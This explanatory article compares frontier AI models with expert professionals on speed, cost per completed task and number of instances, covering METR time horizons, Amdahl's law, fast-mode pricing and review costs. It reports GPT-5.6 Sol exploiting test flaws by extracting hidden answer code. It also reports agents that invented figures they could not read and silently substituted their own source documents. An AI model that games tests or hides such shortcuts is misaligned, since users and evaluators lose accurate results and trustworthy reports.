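# How fast, how cheap and how numerous: frontier AI models compared with expert human labour

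## What is compared when a model's work is set against a professional's?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The earliest models mostly answered questions in text, but companies now use later ones for paid work, including writing and repairing software, filling in forms, analysing data and drafting reports. Compared with a skilled professional, a model tends to finish sooner and cost less per attempt, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. It also fails more often on long or difficult work, and much of the dispute over the value of AI labour is about how far those failures offset the gains.

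The comparison matters outside the labour market because power has usually required staff. Anyone who wanted to run a large research programme, break into many computer networks or canvass a whole country needed a large staff, who could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If models can do much of that work, a few people might buy it, or AI systems might do it for ends of their own. Research gets particular attention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years of progress in months once AI agents do AI research.

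### Tokens, agents, harnesses and instances

Suppose an accounting firm asks a model to fill in a client's tax return, one of the jobs demonstrated in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for the model of that name. The model receives the client's papers and the firm's instructions as tokens, units of text that each cover about three quarters of an English word. Papers of 7,500 words come to roughly 10,000 tokens.

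Providers bill by the token, usually at three prices. Input tokens are text the model reads for the first time. Output tokens are text it writes, and they cost several times as much. Cached tokens are text the model has read earlier in the job, which the provider has stored in processed form and often bills at around a tenth of the input price. This discount has a large effect on the bill because a model that works in many steps rereads the whole record of the job at every step. If the tax return takes 50 steps, starts from 10,000 tokens of papers and adds 1,000 tokens to the record each time, the model reads 1,725,000 tokens, of which only 59,000 are new. With cached text at a tenth of the price, reading costs less than a seventh of what it would without the discount.

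A model that works step by step with tools is called an agent. On the tax return, it opens the client's bank statement, copies a figure into the form, adds up the figures, finds that the total disagrees with last year's return and looks for the missing entry. A chatbot that explains what line 12 of the form means has a much simpler task.

A model works on a computer through a surrounding program called a harness. When the model writes a request to click, the harness carries it out and returns a picture of the new screen. The harness also supplies the browser and the spreadsheet, stores notes when the record of the job grows too long, and stops to ask the accountant before anything goes to the tax office. Harnesses differ a good deal in quality. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 94 tasks taken from seven companies' actual business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of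 100 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. So a published speed or cost describes a model and a harness together, and a figure given for the model alone is incomplete.

An instance is one running copy of a model working on one task. In tax season the firm can start 400 instances for 400 clients, each with its own client's papers and no information about the others. Agents can also start instances themselves. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter account of early access to the model, describes it directing and checking the work of subagents, some of which ran on other models.

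### Time, cost and numbers as ratios

The time ratio divides a professional's elapsed time by the model's. Elapsed time is clock time from the start of a task to its delivery, including waiting, which can take up most of it. A tax return that needs three hours of an accountant's attention may come back after a week because the accountant had other returns to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on a computer desktop, and scores 72.6%. The 40-minute figure comes from a simulation of the delays and includes the tasks the model got wrong.

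Some studies count only the time a person spends actively working. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster, and were randomly assigned to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This figure compares two groups of assisted people, with no unaided professionals, and excludes the hours when the model worked and the person did not.

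The cost ratio is the model's cost per completed task divided by what a professional would cost for the same task, which is hours multiplied by the loaded hourly cost. The loaded hourly cost is the total an employer pays for an hour of someone's work. In the United States, it starts from the wage tables that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for each occupation. An annual wage of $124,800, divided by 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours), gives $60 an hour. The employer also pays for health insurance, pension contributions, payroll taxes and paid leave. A multiplier of about 1.3 is a common allowance for these, which brings the hourly cost to $78. Including offices, equipment and managers' time would raise it further. Every dollar added makes the model look cheaper, so a cost ratio means little without the hourly figure used to calculate it.

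A model's cost per completed task is all the spending on attempts, failures, review and repair, divided by the number of acceptable results. In an invented example, a professional at $78 an hour does a four-hour task for $312. An agent attempts ten such tasks at $6 each, and a professional spends half an hour checking each result, which adds $390. Seven results are acceptable, and the professional does the other three from scratch for $936. The total is $1,386, or about $139 per completed task. The agent is 52 times cheaper per attempt but only a little over twice as cheap per completed task. The "under $6 an hour" at which Latent.Space priced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is likewise not directly comparable with a $78 wage, because an hour of running the model and an hour of professional work produce different amounts of finished work.

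The comparison also depends on what counts as "acceptable". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If no result is acceptable, the cost per completed task can't be calculated, however cheap the attempts are.

The last ratio compares the number of instances that can run with the number of people available for the same work. The supply of chips limits the number of instances, while training and recruitment limit the number of people. A person works about 40 of the week's 168 hours and an instance can work all of them, so even an instance no faster than a person covers the hours of about four people. Whether 1,000 instances can do the work of 4,000 people depends on whether the work can be split into pieces.

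### The time horizon

The usual way to state how hard a task a model can manage is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, normally 50% or 80%. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. With t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

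success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Those two values fix b at about 0.8. The curve then implies 66% success on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour ones.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert four hours, not to how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions, so the agent might finish within an hour. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would. An employee who knows the project would need less time, so a four-hour horizon doesn't cover everything that employee does in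 a morning.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of about the length of its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the last group. In measuring task length, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task, because many people or model instances could divide them up.

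METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from this update that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls a January forecast for the end of 2026 with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, which is roughly a work week.

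The error ranges are very wide. The table gives the 50% horizons of three earlier models, with METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Date of figure | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
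| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | June 2026 | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as success | June 2026 | over 270 h | beyond the reliable range |

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally scores such runs as failures, but it does not regard any of the three estimates for the model in the table as robust.

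The horizons are uncertain partly because there are few long tasks. METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in the suite behind the table, none longer than 30 hours, and estimated that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test problem. Errors in the human times carry over into the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time is less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in each variant of that analysis.

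Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always make it harder for AIs by the same amount. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

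The 80% figure is the weaker measurement, though it looks closer to what an employer needs. A researcher at METR has pointed out that, because the curve has only two parameters, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very long tasks. The figure may also be far lower outside the test suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. METR did not measure those higher figures; they are extrapolated from a general index of model ability, which may explain some of the gap. Extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and most of it more likely comes from everyday work being messier than the test tasks.

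### Amdahl's law

Even a very fast agent speeds up only the part of a job that it does. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about adding processors to a computer, and the formula that now carries his name applies to any job with a slow part:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that nothing can shorten, and k is the speed-up of everything else. Take a ten-week project in which one week goes on meetings, approvals and waiting for a supplier, so s is 10%. If agents do the other nine weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks and the speed-up is 5.3. If they do it a hundred times faster, the speed-up is 9.2. The speed-up can never exceed ten, because the one week remains. The result is the same whether k comes from a faster model or from many instances dividing the work.

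In practice s is hard to measure. When a person works with an agent, it includes the time spent writing instructions, waiting for output, checking it and doing some parts by hand, and the researcher at METR argues that measuring this requires records such as screen recordings. A longer time horizon does not shrink s in proportion, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably go wrong in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

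## How much sooner does a model finish the same work?

Estimates of k, the speed-up in Amdahl's formula, usually start from output speed, the number of tokens a model writes per second for one user.

### Writing speed

In late October 2026 the strongest models generated roughly 60 to 100 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a running comparison by a firm that tests models, listed 65 for Claude Fable 5.1, 79 for GPT-6 Astra, 83 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97 for Claude Opus 5.5, each at its highest listed effort setting. Some weaker models were much faster. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 234, and Celeris-1, the fastest on the list, reached 1,663.

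These speeds exclude the wait before the answer starts. Most current models first write working notes, called reasoning, which can be long at high effort. GPT-6 Astra starts its answer after about 3 seconds at its lowest effort setting and about 200 seconds at its highest. Artificial Analysis later included this wait in its speed figures, which puts the same model at 45 to 49 tokens a second.

People read, type and think far more slowly than models write. An adult reads English prose at around 240 words a minute, or 5 tokens a second, and an ordinary typist manages perhaps 50 words a minute, or 1 token a second. Epoch AI assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. A model that writes 80 tokens a second is therefore about 70 times as fast as a person typing and a little under ten times as fast as a person thinking. The comparison with thinking is more useful,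 because a professional spends more of the day working out what to write than typing it, and much of a model's text is reasoning too. It is still rough, because nobody thinks only in words, and a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an experienced accountant sees immediately.

How much a model writes often affects the wait more than how fast it writes. Artificial Analysis runs models through nine tests of office work, coding and science. Its *Comparison of Models* gives the average time per task, which it calculates by dividing the tokens written by the speed. GPT-6 Astra takes 3.1 minutes per task at its lowest effort setting and 19.2 minutes at its highest, mainly because it writes about five times as much, while its speed hardly changes. Its score on the combined index rises from 43 to 57. The second-highest setting scores 55 in 9.4 minutes, so gaining the last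 two points roughly doubles the time. Claude Fable 5.2, the top model on the index in late November, scored 65 at maximum effort and took 41.5 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

### What a faster answer costs

In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. It cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against the usual $5 and $25 (Willison, 2026, *Speed up responses with fast mode*). Later services were either cheaper or much faster. In August OpenAI announced that a limited group of customers could run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). The following month OpenAI offered a milder fast mode with GPT-6 Astra, and by November Anthropic was selling a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

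| Service | Date | Speed against standard | Price against standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 14 times | OpenAI gave no price |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | September 2026 | up to 2 times | 2 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | November 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |

Speed costs extra because of how chips serve a model. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, from memory and compute with them. The fetch takes much of the time, and it takes equally long for one user or a hundred, so providers process many users' requests together in a batch. Each extra user raises the throughput, the total number of tokens the chips produce per second, but also adds some arithmetic to every pass through the weights, so everyone's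 text comes out a little more slowly.

Anthropic describes fast mode only as a configuration that puts speed ahead of cost efficiency. In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, Goedecke infers from the price and speed that it uses small batches, and compares it to a bus that leaves as soon as one passenger boards, with that passenger paying for the empty seats. After a reader's correction, Goedecke conceded that waiting for other passengers delays only the first token, and that later tokens come sooner mainly because a smaller batch needs less arithmetic. Another reader proposed that the system might instead work ahead on several guesses at the coming text and discard the wrong ones, which would also use more computing per token.

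An invented example shows how the November prices could arise. Suppose a set of chips serves 100 users at 50 tokens a second each, or 5,000 tokens a second in total. If the provider cuts the batch to 20 users and each gets 125 tokens a second, the total falls to 2,500. Each token then takes twice as much chip time, so the provider doubles the price, and each fast user takes up the capacity of five ordinary ones. At the February price of six times the standard rate, the same reasoning gives fifteen ordinary users. Prices also reflect competition and demand, so the drop from six times to twice the standard rate doesn't prove that fast serving became cheaper to provide.

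Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic charges half the standard price for batch processing, in which it takes large volumes of requests for later delivery. It listed Fable 5.1 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens in batch processing, against $10 and $50 for immediate answers. *Claude Model Pricing*, an earlier Anthropic price sheet, listed one model's output at $12.50 per million tokens in batch processing and $150 in fast mode, twelve times as much. The fastest and cheapest services run the chips in different ways, so a buyer who pays for top speed gives up some of the model's advantage over human experts in price and numbers.

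Cerebras gets around the trade-off, at least partly, by building a different chip. A Cerebras chip has an area of about 70 square inches, compared with just over one for an ordinary AI chip such as Nvidia's H100. Each Cerebras chip has 44 gigabytes of fast memory, according to the company's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026). The model's weights stay in that memory, spread over several chips if the model is large, so they don't have to be fetched from slower outside memory. OpenAI's first product on these chips, in February, was a smaller and weaker model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second. Goedecke thought the speed wasn't worth the loss in quality, since users spend more time on a model's mistakes than on waiting for it. Ultrafast removes that objection because it runs the full GPT-5.6 Sol.

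Paying for speed isn't always worthwhile. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and standard speed for long unattended jobs. Switching modes mid-job also costs extra, because the two modes keep separate caches and the customer pays the full input price for the whole record again. For a 60,000-token record on Fable 5.2, that is about 96 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a standard price of 20 cents per million cached tokens, so rereading the same record from the cache costs just over a cent.

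### From faster text to faster tasks

Most professional tasks also involve opening files, running code, loading web pages and waiting for results, and a faster chip for the model doesn't speed up any of these. Cerebras measured the effect on GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models. On 31 July 2026 it ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness at medium effort, once at standard speed and once on Ultrafast. Ultrafast generated text up to 14 times faster but finished whole tasks only 5.6 times faster.

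Amdahl's law turns those two numbers into an estimate of how the original time was divided. If s is the share of the time that went on everything except writing, then

1/5.6 = s + (1 − s)/14

which gives s ≈ 0.115. Text generation therefore took about 88% of the original time. Because 14 is the maximum gain, the true share may be higher. If the text came out only ten times faster on average, the share would be about 91%. The estimate also assumes that the model wrote about as much in both runs.

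On a task that took 20 minutes at standard speed, the model would have spent 17.7 minutes writing and 2.3 minutes waiting for tools. On Ultrafast, the writing takes about 1.3 minutes and the tools still take 2.3, so about two-thirds of the remaining time doesn't depend on the chips that run the model. Even if the model wrote instantly, the task would be at most 8.7 times faster than at standard speed. Cerebras sells the chips, so it had a reason to choose a favourable test, and GDPval probably is one, because its tasks mostly produce documents and spreadsheets and involve little waiting for anything outside the model.

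The speed-up can be much smaller in research. OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and it expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day. Whether it does depends on how much of the night goes to the agent's own work and how much to running experiments. Suppose an agent writes for half an hour and the experiment it has set up then trains a model for six hours. Writing 14 times faster cuts the half-hour to about two minutes and the whole job from 6 hours 30 minutes to 6 hours 2 minutes, a speed-up of 1.08 times. If the agent spent most of the night reading logs and rewriting code, the speed-up could come close to the one on GDPval.

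### People and agents on the same tasks

These figures compare models with faster models. To compare models with professionals, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, timed both on the same 16 tasks. The tasks covered five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They included checking attendance records, predicting stock prices, designing a logo and building a company's landing page. The researchers chose the five skills using a US government database of occupations. They estimate that the skills matter in 287 occupations that use computers and in 71.9% of the daily tasks in those jobs.

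For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers with relevant training and current experience, 48 people in all, and recorded their keystrokes, mouse movements and screens. The freelancers could use any software they liked, and about a quarter of the recorded workflows involved AI tools. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, the commercial agent Manus, and the open-source harness OpenHands running either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A program checked both intermediate and final results.

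On tasks that both a freelancer and an agent completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. Across all tasks, including those the agents got wrong, they took 88.6% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task. The OpenHands agent cost $0.94 a task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, not counting the cost of checking or repairing its work.

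The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to spot. In one task, which the freelancers found trivial, the agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the pictures, so it invented plausible numbers and handed over the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In another, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports its user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. Wang and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this, because it may reward a model for producing an output without checking how the model got there.

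The people's work also differed from the agents' in smaller ways that the success rate may not capture. Two of the three people who built the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, but none of the agents did. The people also tended to format their documents more carefully than the agents did.

Much of the agents' speed came from the way they worked. They followed broadly the same steps as the freelancers, but where a person opened a spreadsheet or drawing tool, the agent almost always wrote a short program. Programs appeared in 93.8% of the agents' work, even in design. People averaged 981 recorded actions per task and agents 34, though part of that gap is an effect of the recording, which counts each phrase a person types as an action but a whole file written by an agent as one.

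Wang and colleagues also tried dividing a data analysis task between a person and an agent, Manus, which had failed the task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the job went 68.7% faster than when a person did all of it. However, freelancers who let AI tools do whole tasks were 17.7% slower than those who used none, partly because they spent time checking and debugging.

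The study covers only sixteen tasks, and all its models date from 2025 or earlier, so its success rates are weak evidence about late 2026. The ratio of 8.5 will probably hold up better, and it agrees with METR's finding that agents are several times faster than people on tasks they complete. OpenAI once reported a far higher figure for GDPval, "100 times faster", but that counted only the model's own running time.

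### Working by mouse and screen

Agents' speed advantage over people shrinks when they have to use a computer as people do, by looking at a screen and clicking. Not long ago, they were slower than people at this. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents took tens of minutes on desktop tasks that people finish in a few. Most of the delay came from calls to the model to plan and check its progress, and steps late in a task could take three times as long as steps at the start. Part of that slowdown may come from the growing record of the task that the model has to process. Epoch AI has since measured how long newer models take to produce a first token with reasoning switched off. The wait grows with the length of the input, roughly in proportion for two Claude models and faster than that for two versions of GPT-5.6.

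The current test is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 tasks from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a written guide, matching receipts against bank records, finding an employee's details in an old report and responding to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, compared with about two minutes in the first version of the test. The researchers estimate that 69.6% of the tasks take a person more than an hour.

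GPT-6 Astra took 40 minutes, compared with a human median of 1.6 hours, making it about 2.4 times faster. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI, so it was only 1.3 times faster. Both ratios are rough because OpenAI's simulated times cover only the tasks that run without internet access, while the human median covers all 108 tasks.

The scores behind those times can be much higher than the share of tasks an agent finishes completely. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches, and a task has about 27 checkpoints on average. A claim form with one wrong account code may earn most of the points, even though somebody still has to find the error. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

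Agents are slow at this work because it takes many small steps. At each step the agent looks at a screenshot, decides what to do, clicks, and waits for the screen to change. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, the harness paused for three seconds after every action. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions a task when it took them one at a time, so it spent about 16 minutes a task on pauses alone. Agents also need time to generate text. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens a task in its best run, which would take just over an hour at 60 tokens a second, a plausible speed for that model.

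Models can also work in fewer steps. When Claude Opus 4.8 could send several actions at once, it needed 103 exchanges with the computer per task instead of about 190. GPT-5.5 avoided much of the clicking by devoting 78% of its effort to code and direct changes to files, as Wang and colleagues' agents had done, and it wrote only about 37,000 tokens per task. But it was weaker when a condition appeared only on the screen partway through a task, and it completed just 13% of the tasks. Better harnesses also help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra and an updated Codex harness together finish tasks on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, 1.9 times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol did with the previous setup.

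## What does a completed task cost next to a professional's wage?

In Wang and colleagues' workflow study, the cheapest agent cost 94 cents a task, against $24.79 for a freelancer. The 94 cents covered only an attempt. Somebody still had to check the result and redo the work if it was no good, and on most professional tasks checking and redoing cost far more than the model does.

### The price of one attempt

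In late 2026 the leading models cost roughly $8 to $10 per million tokens of new input text and $40 to $50 per million tokens of output. OpenAI's top prices fell by 20% in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The table, in dollars per million tokens, also shows OpenAI's September prices and the prices that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists for Anthropic's September model. It includes a cheap Google model, which a more expensive one replaced in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

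| Model | Date of price | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 2.00 | – | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | until July 2026 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.50 |

A model's price per token is a poor guide to what a task costs, because models differ so much in how many tokens they use. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices and tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. But at maximum effort, an average task from the index cost $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 tokens a task and GPT-6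 Astra wrote 27,000. At $50 per million tokens, that output cost $3.90 and $1.35, which explains a little over half of the gap. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra cost 82 cents a task.

Bigger jobs cost more. In the same September tests, a coding task cost $7.09 with GPT-6 Astra. AA-Briefcase tasks are drawn from simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the tasks cost $17.79 each with Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 with Claude Fable 5. At a loaded cost of $78 an hour, $22.30 pays for about 17 minutes of a professional's time.

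At the cheap end of the market, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost under four cents a task in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. On one set of business tasks, Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost three cents, and their scores differed by 12 points. The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. In November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score at about 15% of the cost per task.

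All of these averages depend on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.76 a task on 1 September. Eight days later its figure for the same model was $7.63, and a later version of the index gives $10.85. The input and output prices hadn't changed, but Artificial Analysis had changed its mix of tests, and the model's score fell from 66 to 53 and then to 50. A cost per task from one index therefore can't be compared with one from another, or with a wage, without knowing how much work a task contains.

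### Why agents use so many tokens, and why the bill varies

Agents use far more text than chatbots do. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models repair 500 real software bugs, four times each. Repairing a bug took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem answered in one go.

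Most of those tokens come from rereading the record of the job, and the amount of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The model read 1,725,000 tokens for the 50-step tax return, and would read 5,950,000, or 3.4 times as many, for one with 100 steps. OpenAI also doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices, and raises its output price by half, for any request over 272,000 tokens.

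The cost of this rereading depends on the discount for cached text. Bai and colleagues found that input made up most of the cost even with caching. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output accounted for 51.1% of the cost, though only 2.7% of the tokens, across 2,700 runs of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with 96.3% of the input served from cache. The two results are compatible because the studies used different models with different prices. In September, Anthropic cut its price for cached text from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens, which Artificial Analysis calculated saved about $1.40 on an average task. Dividing $1.40 by the 75-cent cut gives nearly 1.9 million reread tokens per task.

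The same agent given the same instructions can also cost very different amounts from run to run. One run may open the right file at once, while another reads ten wrong ones and carries them all in its record for the rest of the job. In extreme cases, Bai and colleagues saw some runs use up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same bug, but on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal repeated each set-up 15 times and found a typical spread of 1.34, meaning that about two-thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.34 of the middle. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the average Bai and colleagues found.

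Using more tokens does not raise the success rate much. In Bai and colleagues' data, the second-cheapest of four runs succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but costlier runs brought no further gain. The expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on bugs that none of them could fix than on bugs that all of them fixed, in one case about 2 million more, probably because they don't detect that a task is hopeless and stop. Failed attempts can therefore cost more than successful ones.

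A buyer has some control over the average cost of a task. Smékal wrote up each of five bugs in twelve ways, from a full specification to a raw error log. Cutting the full specification to a short description of the problem raised the cost by 29.7%, and by 115% on one bug, without a measurable effect on the success rate or the spread in cost between runs. Predicting the cost is harder. The models' own estimates of their token use correlated at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. Human estimates of difficulty help little more. Of the bugs that experts thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. A single trial run helps much more. Smékal's trials cost 11 cents each and cut the typical error in predicting a new bug's cost from 161% to 36%.

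### Adding review and rework

For a single piece of professional work, a factor of two in the token bill hardly matters. The simplest way to use an agent is to let it try once, have a professional check the result, and have the professional do the job from scratch if the result fails. The expected cost is then

expected cost = a + r + (1 − p) × h

where a is the cost of the attempt, r the cost of the review, p the chance that the result is acceptable and h the cost of a professional doing the whole task.

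A seven-hour task costs $700 (h) when done by a professional at $100 an hour. An agent attempts it for $2, which is 350 times cheaper, but an hour's review adds $100. If the agent succeeds half the time and the professional does the task when it fails, the expected cost is 2 + 100 + 0.5 × 700 = $452, which is 1.5 times cheaper than the professional alone. At 85% success, the cost is 2 + 100 + 105 = $207, which is 3.4 times cheaper. Even an agent that never failed would cost $102, which is 6.9 times cheaper, because the reviewer can't know in advance that it never fails and must still check its work.

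The model's $2 bill has almost no effect on any of these results. If the model were free, $452 would become $450. One extra percentage point of success saves $7, so it is worth paying $20 instead of $2 for a model that succeeds three points more often. For the same reason, firms pay $3.48 for a Claude Fable 5 attempt when a DeepSeek attempt costs three cents. On a $700 task, the more expensive model only has to succeed half a percentage point more often to make up the difference.

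An agent saves money only if p is greater than (a + r)/h, here about 15%. Below that, the buyer pays for reviews that mostly end in rejection. When the attempt costs next to nothing and the reviewer earns the same as the person doing the work, the wage cancels out too, and the saving is about

1 / (R/H + 1 − p)

where R and H are the hours of review and of original work. This is Amdahl's law for an infinitely fast agent, with review and rework as the share that nothing shortens. An agent that is far cheaper than an American lawyer per attempt, and less dramatically cheaper than an Indian one, would save both firms about the same percentage.

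Retrying a failed task before falling back on the professional may save little, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. Suppose the tasks split into thirds as they did for GPT-5, always solved, never solved and mixed, with a 50% chance of success on the mixed third. Allowing a second attempt then lowers the average cost only from $452 to $445, because most tasks that fail once fail again and the firm pays for a second review each time. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, a second attempt would lower the expected cost to $328, and repeating until something passes would lower it to $102/0.5 = $204.

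The formula can overstate the cost of using a model, because a professional can often repair a bad draft for less than the cost of starting over. It also assumes that the review catches every bad result, so it leaves out the cost of errors that reviewers miss.

### GDPval

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that frontier models could do professional tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The claim came from GDPval, a benchmark described by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025). They started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP and picked the occupations in them with the largest total wages, leaving out any not done mainly on a computer. The 44 occupations they chose include lawyers, nurses and accountants, and together pay about $3 trillion a year.

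Professionals from each occupation then wrote 30 tasks based on their own work, 1,320 in all. They had at least four years' experience, 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Every task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck. Other experts reviewed each task about five times.

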